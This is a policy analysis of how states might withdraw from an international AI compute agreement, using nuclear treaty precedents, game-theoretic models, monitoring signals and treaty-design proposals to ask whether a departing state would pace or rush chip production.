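Most states would also depend on foreign machines, memory and spare parts. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have interests of their own and would bargain over them. A departing state would want to keep such suppliers on its side, much as Iran at first avoided pushing the Europeans towards Washington. Once the suppliers stop delivering, restraint gains the state nothing, though by then it may be unable to go much faster. A state that expected a cut-off would buy as much as it could before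 it announced anything. Chinese companies stocked up on chip-making machines in 2023, before Dutch export limits took full effect.

### Reasons to rush

Iran lost no ground to its rivals by enriching slowly, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and Israel almost certainly did. But a state that left an AI compute agreement would free the others to make more chips. If two states with the chips and plants of the invented example both restarted from a halt, one at full speed and the other at a fifth of that, they would have 1.9 million and 1.18 million chips after a year. The slower state could offer to keep holding back in exchange for concessions, but it would fall further behind every month it waited for an offer, so it could keep waiting only if the other state held back too.

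A deal that let chips accumulate could make a rush more tempting. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, estimates the effect. Plan A would stop progress in AI software while computing power kept growing, by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and another 100 by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway cycle, in which AI systems improve their own successors, about five times faster. A cycle that would have taken a year would therefore run 25 times faster in 2033, taking about two weeks, and roughly 600 times faster in 2040, taking less than a day. A state that feared its rival might start such a cycle would be tempted to start one first.

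Nobody has observed such a cycle, so the multipliers are guesses. Even if they are right, they support rushing research and training more than rushing production. Chips that left the plant three months after a two-week breakout would be too late to help, but in a contest that lasted for years, new chips would do much to decide the outcome. Rushing production makes most sense for a state that expects a long contest and does not already hold a huge stock.

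Slow production also costs money, about $2.5 billion a month in the earlier example, and someone has to make the owners bear that cost. Friedman stresses that American laboratories and data centres are private, that Congress controls legislation and spending, and that courts decide property claims. American limits on chip companies would probably rest on laws passed to carry out the agreement. After leaving it, the government would need a new legal reason to hold the companies back, and they would fight it. In Iran a state agency ran the centrifuges, so it took a government order to enrich faster. American chip companies might speed up production unless the government stopped them. China's government can direct companies more easily, so it could more easily choose a pace.

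A great power also has less reason to fear open attack. A rival that bombed chip plants in the United States or China would be attacking a nuclear-armed state, whereas the 2025 strikes hit Iran, which had no nuclear weapons and had recently lost its best air defences.

### Which facts tip the balance

In the invented nuclear example, a sprint was better than small steps if the chance that it brought an attack, *p*, was below 34 per cent. The table changes one fact at a time to fit a state with chip plants. Its values are also invented.

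| Change to the example | Value of stepping | Value of a sprint | A sprint is better if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 20 − 50*p* | 34% |
| Slow production loses income worth 2 | 1 | 20 − 50*p* | 38% |
| A finished capability brings a decisive lead and is worth 40, not 20 | 3 | 40 − 70*p* | 53% |
| Suppliers cut the state off, so a sprint yields only a partial capability, worth 4 | 3 | 4 − 34*p* | 3% |
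| A great power: stepping brings no attack, but an attack would cost 300, not 30 | 6.4 | 20 − 320*p* | 4% |

Lost income has little effect on how likely an attack must be before a state should pace its chip production rather than rush it. The prospect of a decisive lead has a large effect, so two governments that agree about the danger of attack could still choose differently because one expects more from AI. Dependence on foreign suppliers has the largest effect in favor of pacing. A state that cannot produce the chips without them should almost never rush, even if an attack is unlikely.

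The last row gives a reason to doubt that great powers can rush safely. An attack on a great power could turn into a nuclear war, so a great power should accept much less risk of attack than Iran would. Whether it rushes then depends on whether the chance of attack is closer to 1 per cent or 5 per cent, which no government can estimate reliably. Leaders who think no rival would dare to strike will treat the chance as zero and rush.

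Pacing is a realistic choice only if the agreement capped or halted production. To pace itself after leaving an agreement that only tracked chips, a state would have to produce fewer than it did as a member, which would make a poor threat. After a halt, the state has to get idle plants working again, and outsiders could easily mistake that delay for restraint.

### How great powers have left other agreements

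Great powers have usually done what an arms agreement had barred soon after they were free to, because they had prepared beforehand. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped nuclear tests in late 1958, without a treaty or inspectors, while they negotiated a ban. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing. The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. Within about two months it had tested more than 50 devices, including the largest bomb ever exploded.

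The Soviet Union rushed back to nuclear testing in 1961. It began preparing in secret, after Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists of the decision in July. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test, but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. The Soviet Union gained several months by keeping its laboratories ready. The two countries were still able to reach a later deal, and in 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests.

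Finke (2026), *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys how several treaties handled withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, allowed a member to leave on two years' notice without giving a reason. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, and the treaty lapsed two years later. Japan's navy had asked in 1934 for designs for the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size, and construction began in November 1937. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. The United States left it in June 2002 after six months' notice and started building silos for interceptor missiles in Alaska two days later. It did not install the first interceptor until 2004.

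The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet missiles launched from land with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and said it would stay if Russia destroyed a missile that Washington considered illegal. Russia did not, and the United States left on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a land-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. It first sent a launcher of this kind abroad in 2024. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles before the United States did. Scher and colleagues note that Russia did not announce until 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty.

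The closest parallel to Iran's steps is Russia's suspension in February 2023 of its participation in New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia alleged American non-compliance but said it would keep to the numerical limits. It stopped sharing data and did not resume inspections. The United States replied by withholding its own data and notifications and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. The State Department called these measures proportionate and reversible, and meant them to bring Russia back into compliance. Neither side reversed its steps before the treaty expired in February 2026, so the American measures failed. However, American officials reported no large Russian build-up above the limits during that time.

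Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they leave out great powers that thought about leaving and stayed. The weapons also had no commercial value, so governments faced no companies eager to sell more. Still, in the four faster exits, the first test or construction work came quickly, and deployment then took years, at a pace that depended on engineering and budgets. Chip production would fit that pattern. In the slower case, Russia gave up little by holding back, because it had no obvious need for more warheads and the United States was also staying within the limits. A state that expected to need more chips would give up more by holding back.

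### Why restraint gets harder as chips accumulate

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a reason why restraint between great powers may not last. He models a leading state and a follower that both pause AI research while their stocks of chips keep growing, and asks how long the follower would take to catch up if it secretly resumed research while the leader stayed paused. The model covers secret breaches, not open exits, but it helps show what an open exit would be worth.

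The follower starts six months behind and advances by doing its own research and copying the leader's ideas. Copying closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets close. In the simplest version of the model, the follower catches a stopped leader after ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's judgment that a six-month lead would last about 12 months after the leader stopped. That implies a *u* of about 3.9, so copying supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress at first.

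Gan then assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause. Because research has diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only every twelve months. A follower that starts in secret after two years has four times its original research capacity, although the visible gap has not changed. Copying gets no faster, so the catch-up time falls by about half instead of three quarters.

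| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Value of keeping the deal, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The last column comes from a game between the two governments. Each values a kept agreement at 2.5 before monitoring costs, an open race at 1, and a secret breach that nobody answers in time at 3.2. If the other side finds the breach in time, it restarts its own research, and the cheat gets only the value of a race. Cheating has no advantage over keeping the agreement once the chance of discovery within the catch-up time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. As the catch-up time shrinks, both governments must spend more on monitoring to keep that chance at 32 per cent. After these costs, the value of a kept agreement to each government falls below that of a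 race at month 18.9 and is only 0.70 at month 24.

That date depends heavily on the inputs. Gan says that no evidence guides some of the national values, and the 12-month starting point is another group's judgment. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the two governments would never sign. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and no agreement would be worthwhile at the basic monitoring cost. The model also treats the loss of the lead as decisive. Yet in Gan's simulation, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a 36-month pause, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front and its own research is much slower.

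If a state leaves openly, the other side can restart at once, so the leaver loses the advantage of secrecy. With Gan's values, its payoff is then 1. For the first year and a half that is worse than staying, but afterwards it is better. Under this model, we would therefore expect a state either to prepare secretly before announcing its exit or, once monitoring had become too expensive, to leave openly and then race. The model cannot represent a slow, announced restart, because each government can only pause or advance.

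Outside the game, however, Gan finds that a leader can move slowly without losing its lead. At full speed the leader uses half of its computing power for research. If it used only 0.85 per cent, it would still finish ahead of a follower working at full speed, but only barely. A leading state therefore has more room to pace than one that is behind. This supports the earlier point about relative position, though a large enough lead gives a state some time.

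The pressure in Gan's model comes from chips that both sides keep adding during the pause. If the agreement capped chip stocks, research capacity would stop growing and the catch-up time would stop falling. When a state leaves a capped agreement and restarts its plants, the time other states have to respond starts to shrink. It shrinks slowly if the plants run at a fifth of full speed, which gives a departing state that wants to bargain a good reason to choose that pace.

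### How much warning should a state give?

Treaties usually require members to give notice before leaving, and proposed notice periods for AI treaties range from four months to a year. Finke recommends four months for a treaty in which NATO members and China limit the computing power used to train AI. He assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips, so their main reason to comply is to protect their reputations.

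Finke considers a country outside the treaty that has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre for them. Members must be able to leave soon enough to stay ahead of it. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but the fastest anyone has completed a frontier data centre is about 4 months. Finke uses the shorter figure. He cites a survey of 86 international agreements in which four months falls at the 28th percentile, so it would be fairly short but not unusual.

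Finke admits his figure would change if data centres went up faster, or if members could see such a project coming. He would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider could catch up. He also proposes that the treaty expire after five years unless members agree on conditions for relaxing it or extend it for two more years.

Scher and colleagues worry instead that a departing member will race ahead of everyone else. Article XV of their draft treaty requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state must hand over its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment to places approved by the council, or make them permanently unusable. Inspectors would certify that the state could no longer train dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond anything they readily found in past treaties. They want them because one country leaving to race could lead others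 to follow.

A state that obeyed Article XV would have no chip plants left. A state that wanted chips would have to break the article, and its exit would be unlawful however slowly it restarted production. But the draft's Article XII still gives such a state a reason to go slowly. Members may take "Protective Actions" ranging from cyberattacks to air strikes, but except in emergencies they must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. An open, slow restart would make it hard for a rival to claim an emergency, while a rush would make it easy. A member that attacks must also state publicly what would make it stop, and commit to stopping then. This is close to what Schelling meant by assurance, and it gives the departing state a reason to give way.

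Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions. The United States and China would be even harder to stop. One of the stronger options they list is a lock inside every new chip that needs regular approval from several members. If a state left, the others could withhold approval and its chips would stop working. This might discourage a state from leaving, but one that left anyway would have a strong reason to rush production, because it would need to replace its whole stock quickly.

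The length of the notice period matters less than whether inspectors stay during it. In the invented example, a state that secretly restarted idle plants at full speed on the day it gave notice would have 100,000 extra chips after four months and 900,000 after twelve. A long notice period without inspectors would therefore help a state that cheats. Even with inspectors present, a state could use the time to train staff, order machines and build data centres, as Japan used its two years of notice to prepare its battleships.

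### Would the threat of sabotage slow a state down?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to deter dangerous AI projects without a treaty. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* sets out their argument. A state that builds superintelligence could threaten its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Its rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks, and the threat alone might be enough to deter it. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

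Sabotage can delay a state's program without stopping it. Scher and colleagues mention Stuxnet, computer code that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010 and that the United States and Israel reportedly created. But Iran rebuilt and later enriched far more uranium.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that such a balance would be stable. It requires rivals to see each other's projects clearly and be able to disrupt them. Security at an AI project would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments in. They think both conditions probably hold while training needs thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change, and they rate the risk of war as high. They also list as an open question how long a state would take to make AI chips or build a data centre from different starting points. Without an answer,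 neither side can tell how long it can safely wait before acting.

*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more harshly that the threats never settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, and that uncertainty about the threats makes miscalculation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. They argue that states will threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, so the remaining question is which measures would make those threats stabilising. This is a fair answer to critics who would prefer no threats at all, but it does not show that the threats would be believable.

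Forethought questions whether deterrence would hold under Plan A, in which each power could destroy the other's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side fires first, but if the United States broke the deal, China would have to start the destruction, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories, or the United States could soon rebuild. Forethought doubts that leaders would accept such a loss and fears that even a few days of hesitation could be fatal. A state that shares this doubt has less reason to pace its chip production.

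Threats of sabotage would also deter training more than chip production. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to sabotage projects that look like imminent threats to their survival, and a factory making more chips is at most a distant threat. A state could therefore rush production while holding back from forbidden training, much as Iran stockpiled uranium enriched to 60 per cent without enriching it to 90. Its rivals would then choose between attacking a factory that also serves ordinary customers and accepting that the state could later train faster with more chips.

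### A forecast by type of state

The percentages in this table are judgments, not results from a model or dataset. Each is the chance that a state would pace its production, meaning that for most of the first year it would choose to run its AI chip plants at less than half the rate its equipment and supplies allowed. They assume that the agreement had capped or halted production.

| State and circumstances | Most likely conduct | Chance of deliberate pacing |
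|---|---|---|
| The United States or China leaves, and the other restarts at once | As fast as equipment allows | 10% |
| The United States or China leaves over the terms, and the other stays within the limits | A quick first step, then a gradual build-up | 40% |
| China leaves, and foreign suppliers cut it off | Low output because of shortages | 15% |
| An American ally with large plants, such as South Korea, leaves | Small, announced steps with a demand | 60% |
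| A state without advanced chip plants leaves | No production to pace | Not applicable |

The first two rows differ because a state's pace depends heavily on what its rival does. If both great powers restart, neither can hold back for long without falling behind, and neither has much reason to expect a concession. If one stays within the limits, the other loses less by going slowly, as Russia did when it suspended New START. The figure for that case is still below half because American companies would press for full production and most of the earlier exits were quick. It should probably be a little lower if only the United States restarts than if only China does, because China's government can hold its companies back more easily.

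If suppliers cut China off, its chip output might be low enough to look like deliberate restraint for a year or more. Shortages would be the more likely cause, and China would probably be using nearly all the capacity it had.

South Korea makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory but depends on American protection and on foreign machines. It gave up its French reprocessing contract in the 1970s when the United States threatened the alliance, and it would have similar reasons to be cautious about chips. It would also be unlikely to leave a compute agreement, so the 60 per cent applies to a rare event.

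States such as Iran and North Korea cannot make advanced AI chips, so after leaving an agreement they would have to decide what to do with the chips they had bought or smuggled. Showing a few to inspectors might bring a diplomatic offer, but it would also reveal to a stronger rival where to strike. After the 2025 strikes on its nuclear sites, Iran at least would probably hide its chips.

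## How can other states read a slow restart, and how should they answer it?

When a state slowly restarts forbidden work in plain view, it may be bargaining, going as fast as its equipment allows, or using the visible work as cover for something faster elsewhere. Other governments usually have to respond before they know which. Punishing a state that wanted a deal may lose the deal, but making concessions to one that is hiding a second programme gives it time to finish.

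### What to look for

| Sign | Bargaining | Incapacity | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Likely, and the state keeps to its dates | Possible, with missed dates | Likely, but only for the visible plant |
| Price for reversal | Clear, and someone could pay it | Often vague | Vague, or rises when someone offers to pay |
| Inspectors and cameras | Stay | May stay or go | Go, or stay only at the declared plant |
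| Idle capacity | Working machines stand unused | Little or none | Unused machines at the visible plant |
| Stockpiling of inputs | Roughly what the visible plant needs | Shortages | More than the visible plant could use |
| Earlier steps, once others met the demand | Undone | Undone if they were worth little | Undone only where inspectors can look |

A state gives up almost nothing by announcing a step, so advance notice is weak evidence that it is holding back. North Korea announced nearly all its steps in 2002–03 while it worked close to full speed.

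A stated demand is more useful if someone could meet it. In 2008 North Korea wanted the United States to take it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism, which Washington could do alone. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility, UN nuclear watchdog* (2026) describes an extension at Yongbyon that North Korea began in mid-September 2026 and had finished on the outside by late October. Kim Jong Un has said that he could return to talks if the United States drops its "hostile policy" and respects North Korea's nuclear status, but he has not said what he would want in return for closing the plant.

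Iran has increased its demands for readmitting inspectors to its bombed sites. The Cairo agreement of September 2025 dealt with practical concerns such as safety and contamination. In November 2026 Grossi said that Iran now wanted a wider political agreement first, according to *غروسي* (2026), an Arabic report in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Growing demands can mean that a state does not really want an agreement. But Israel and the United States had attacked Iran again in the meantime, which would lead most governments to ask for more.

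The best early sign is usually whether inspectors and cameras stay, because a state with a hidden programme has the most reason to remove them. This sign is weaker after an attack. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action against Iran has twice followed IAEA findings, and that Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. The United States has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran said could tempt inspectors to spy. An Iranian government that wanted a deal might therefore still keep inspectors out.

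Purchases can reveal work that nobody has seen. Suppose a state says it is making 20,000 AI chips a month but buys enough memory for 60,000. The extra memory may be going to a second plant, or to a warehouse in case foreign suppliers cut the state off. Inspectors could settle the question by visiting the warehouse. Without inspections, other governments would know only that the memory had arrived.

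The strongest evidence of a state's intentions is that it reversed earlier steps when others met its demands, but this evidence comes late and the state may change its mind. *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the IAEA has identified another enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which North Korea purportedly decommissioned after talks and reactivated in 2021. If that account is right, North Korea reversed a step and later took it again. Any government that did not know about the plant could not have given North Korea credit for closing it.

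### How far should one step change a government's mind?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government initially puts the chance that a restart is bargaining at 50 per cent, incapacity at 30 per cent and cover at 20 per cent. It then sees an announced step, with monitors still in place. It thinks a bargaining state would do this with probability 0.8, a state that could go no faster with probability 0.3, and a state using cover with probability 0.2. Under Bayes' rule, the government multiplies each starting figure by the matching probability, which gives 0.40, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total, 0.53, gives the new estimates.

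| | Bargaining | Incapacity | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability of an announced step with monitors kept | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Estimate after seeing it | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| Probability of expelling the monitors | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Estimate after seeing that instead | 17% | 30% | 53% |

Expelling the monitors leaves the estimate of incapacity at 30 per cent, because in this example it is no evidence of whether the state could go faster. Finding idle machines is. Suppose the monitors stay and later find working machines switched off. The government would put the probability of that at 0.7 if the state is bargaining, 0.1 if it can go no faster and 0.5 if it is using the slow restart as cover. The estimates become 91 per cent for bargaining, 3 per cent for incapacity and 6 per cent for cover. The finding almost rules out incapacity but barely changes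 the estimate of cover, since a state with a hidden plant can also leave the visible one idle.

A state that knows what others look for can also imitate a bargainer. If a state using the restart as cover would keep its monitors with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, an announced step by a state that keeps its monitors would leave the estimated probability of cover at about 20 per cent, where it started. Keeping monitors is therefore much better evidence if they can inspect sites beyond the declared plant, because a state with something to hide then has a reason to expel them.

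The figures also depend on what happened before the expulsion. If attackers had just bombed the state's plants, and the government thought that a bargaining state or an incapable one would then expel the monitors with probability 0.5, its estimate of cover would rise only to about 29 per cent, compared with 53 per cent in the table.

Libnanews (2026) similarly, and rightly, treats the IAEA's inability to rule out diversion of nuclear material in Iran as a gap in oversight and not as evidence of diversion. However, Iran's refusal to close that gap is some evidence of diversion, though weaker than the same refusal would be from a state that had not been bombed.

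### Choosing an answer

| Answer | What it rewards | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Matching concession | Stopping or undoing a step | The state breaches again to be paid again |
| Proportionate countermeasure | Going no further | Both sides keep matching each other upwards |
| Sanctions | Full return, if the promise of relief is believable | A small breach costs as much as a large one |
| Force | Nothing | War, and the loss of inspectors |
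| Waiting | Delay | A state using cover gets time to finish |

Small concessions can protect monitoring for a while. Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* reports that in September 2021 Western governments dropped a planned IAEA rebuke after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring and invited IAEA chief Rafael Grossi to Tehran. Iran took more than two months to host him, and it removed monitoring cameras nine months after the bargain, when the IAEA board censured it. Western governments gave up only a rebuke, so they lost little by trying.

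Larger rewards for reversing a breach can make breaches profitable. If a state loses 3 by breaching and then reversing, and its rivals reward the reversal with 5, the state gains 2 and can do the same again next year. Rivals can reduce this danger by giving only what the agreement had already promised, as the United States did in 2008 when it took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Returning to the original terms helps little if the state left because it thought they were unfair.

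A state can avoid paying by taking a proportionate countermeasure instead. The United States tried this when Russia suspended New START in 2023, but Russia did not return to the treaty. For chips, the obvious countermeasure would be for the other state to restart the same share of its own plants. If both states in the earlier example ran at a fifth of capacity, each would add 180,000 chips in the first year. Neither would gain on the other, but inspectors would later have 360,000 more chips to bring under control.

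Sanctions can remove a state's reason to keep its steps small. If the penalty is the same whether the state makes 180,000 chips in the first year or 900,000, the penalty per chip is five times as high at the lower output. A government that intends to punish any breach severely therefore encourages a large one. Iran's expansion after the censures of 2022 and 2024 is consistent with this, though Iran had other reasons to expand. Sanctions that rise and fall with output would preserve the incentive to keep steps small.

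Force can destroy plants but can also make the remaining danger harder to measure. Inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily before the attacks of June 2025, and The Business Times reports that they can no longer verify the highly enriched stock or 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched uranium. The attacks stopped the enrichment that inspectors knew about. An attack on chip plants would similarly stop new production but leave existing chips wherever their owner had moved them. Even when the invented estimate that a restart is cover reaches 53 per cent, there is a 47 per cent chance that an attack would hit a state that was bargaining or struggling.

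Waiting makes most sense when the state is most likely restarting slowly because it can't go faster, or when more evidence will arrive soon. A chip plant that starts empty delivers nothing for the first few months, so waiting is fairly safe during that time as long as inspectors can see that the state is not using its existing chips for forbidden training. Waiting becomes more dangerous if chip stocks keep growing and other states have less time to respond.

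Governments should react more strongly to the loss of monitoring than to extra output. An announced, monitored restart probably deserves a prompt and limited offer, with a small countermeasure if the state rejects it. Expelling inspectors deserves sanctions even if output has not changed, because it makes every later estimate worse. Attacking a state soon after inspectors report on it weakens this policy, because it gives other states a reason to expel inspectors before any dispute begins.

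### Writing the answer into the treaty

Negotiators could settle some of this in advance by agreeing on **penalties that grow with the size of the breach**. Support for this idea from nuclear disputes comes mostly from what happened without such penalties. The 2015 deal with Iran did not say how much a party could withhold for a given breach, and the Europeans left its one severe penalty, the return of United Nations sanctions, unused for six years after Iran first broke the limits. Nobody has tested graduated penalties in a nuclear dispute of this kind.

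Scher and colleagues list possible penalties in their draft AI treaty: more monitoring, giving up hardware, sanctions, and a recommendation that members take Protective Actions. They do not match these penalties to the size of a breach. Penalties for excess chips could be scaled this way because inspectors can count chips. For example, a state found with 10,000 chips too many might have to switch off 10,000 others until it returned to the limit, while one with 200,000 too many might also face trade sanctions. The United States or China could still block a penalty against itself.

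The draft does make it quicker to establish what happened. A member accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Five days is short compared with the months needed to make chips, but a training run could finish before the explanation arrived.

**Monitoring that survives suspension** is harder to secure, because a state can break the rule that protects it. Financial Express's *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* reports that in June 2026 the IAEA insisted Iran could not suspend its safeguards "under any circumstances". Iran had already done so. Iran's 2021 promise to keep recording was a better model, but it let Iran hold the recordings. A treaty could require cameras to send encrypted recordings every day to a neutral country, which would keep them sealed until the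 dispute ended. The state could still unplug the cameras, but it could not destroy recordings already sent.

Some monitoring can also continue from outside a plant. The INF Treaty allowed inspectors to watch the gates of certain former missile plants for up to thirteen years, and to weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles big enough to carry a missile, without entering the plant. A state in a dispute might tolerate inspectors at the gate more readily than inside. But inspectors at the gate of a chip plant would learn far less, because chips are small and a lorry full of smartphone chips looks much like one full of AI chips.

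Other controls would work inside the chips or around them. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If a treaty required slow cables, a state that expelled inspectors would have to rewire its data centres before it could train at scale. This would give other states some extra time, but no information. Chips that stop working without regular approval would go further, though Scher and colleagues think current remote controls probably have security flaws that owners could exploit. An Astral Codex Ten contributor estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres under Plan A is one to two years away, but nobody has yet had to defend such a system against a government.

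A gap in chip monitoring would be particularly damaging. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors can track every chip made after an agreement begins, they need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. After a suspension, they would have to search again. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites and mainly used public sources, located the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips.

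**Notice periods** have a poor record when the state giving notice decides for itself whether it has met them. In 2003 North Korea cut the three months' notice required to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty to one day. Notice of particular steps may be more useful than notice of withdrawal. Iran gave notice of its new Isfahan plant the day before Israel attacked, but that notice could have worked only if Israel had waited for the inspection.

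A chip agreement could require a state to report how many wafers it starts each month. Because chips take about three months to make, inspectors who checked that figure would know roughly how many chips to expect before any left the plant. Training has no such delay, so members would have to seek approval before a large training run.

A defined route back is the part most often missing. In November 2025, the IAEA told its board that inspectors were working again at many Iranian facilities that the June attacks had not damaged. The next day the board demanded a full accounting, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement. A treaty that set the order of steps in advance might have prevented that clash, or at least made it clearer who had departed from the plan. In June 2026, a week after the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume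 Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. Five months later, inspectors could still visit only Bushehr.

Grossi wants technical steps to begin before a political settlement, but Iran does not. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say that no technical obstacle remains, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026). That may be true, but Iran still fears another attack. A route back should therefore include what the other states will do at each stage, as the 2007 agreement with North Korea did by exchanging fuel oil for work to disable its nuclear facilities. This method has limits, since late deliveries slowed that work and a dispute over verification ended it.

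The draft AI treaty says when Protective Actions must stop, but its article on withdrawal has no procedure for rejoining. In a workable procedure, the returning state might first provide a list of its chips and its factory records. Inspectors could compare these with its memory purchases, and members could restore permitted chip sales in stages as the figures agreed. The procedure would also need to say how many missing chips members would accept. Plan A's designers expect the initial count to miss about 1.5 per cent of existing chips, or roughly 300,000 by Epoch AI's count. Members that had accepted such a gap at the start could reasonably let a state return with a few thousand chips unaccounted for, but not with the 720,000 that might be missing after a year without inspectors in the earlier example.
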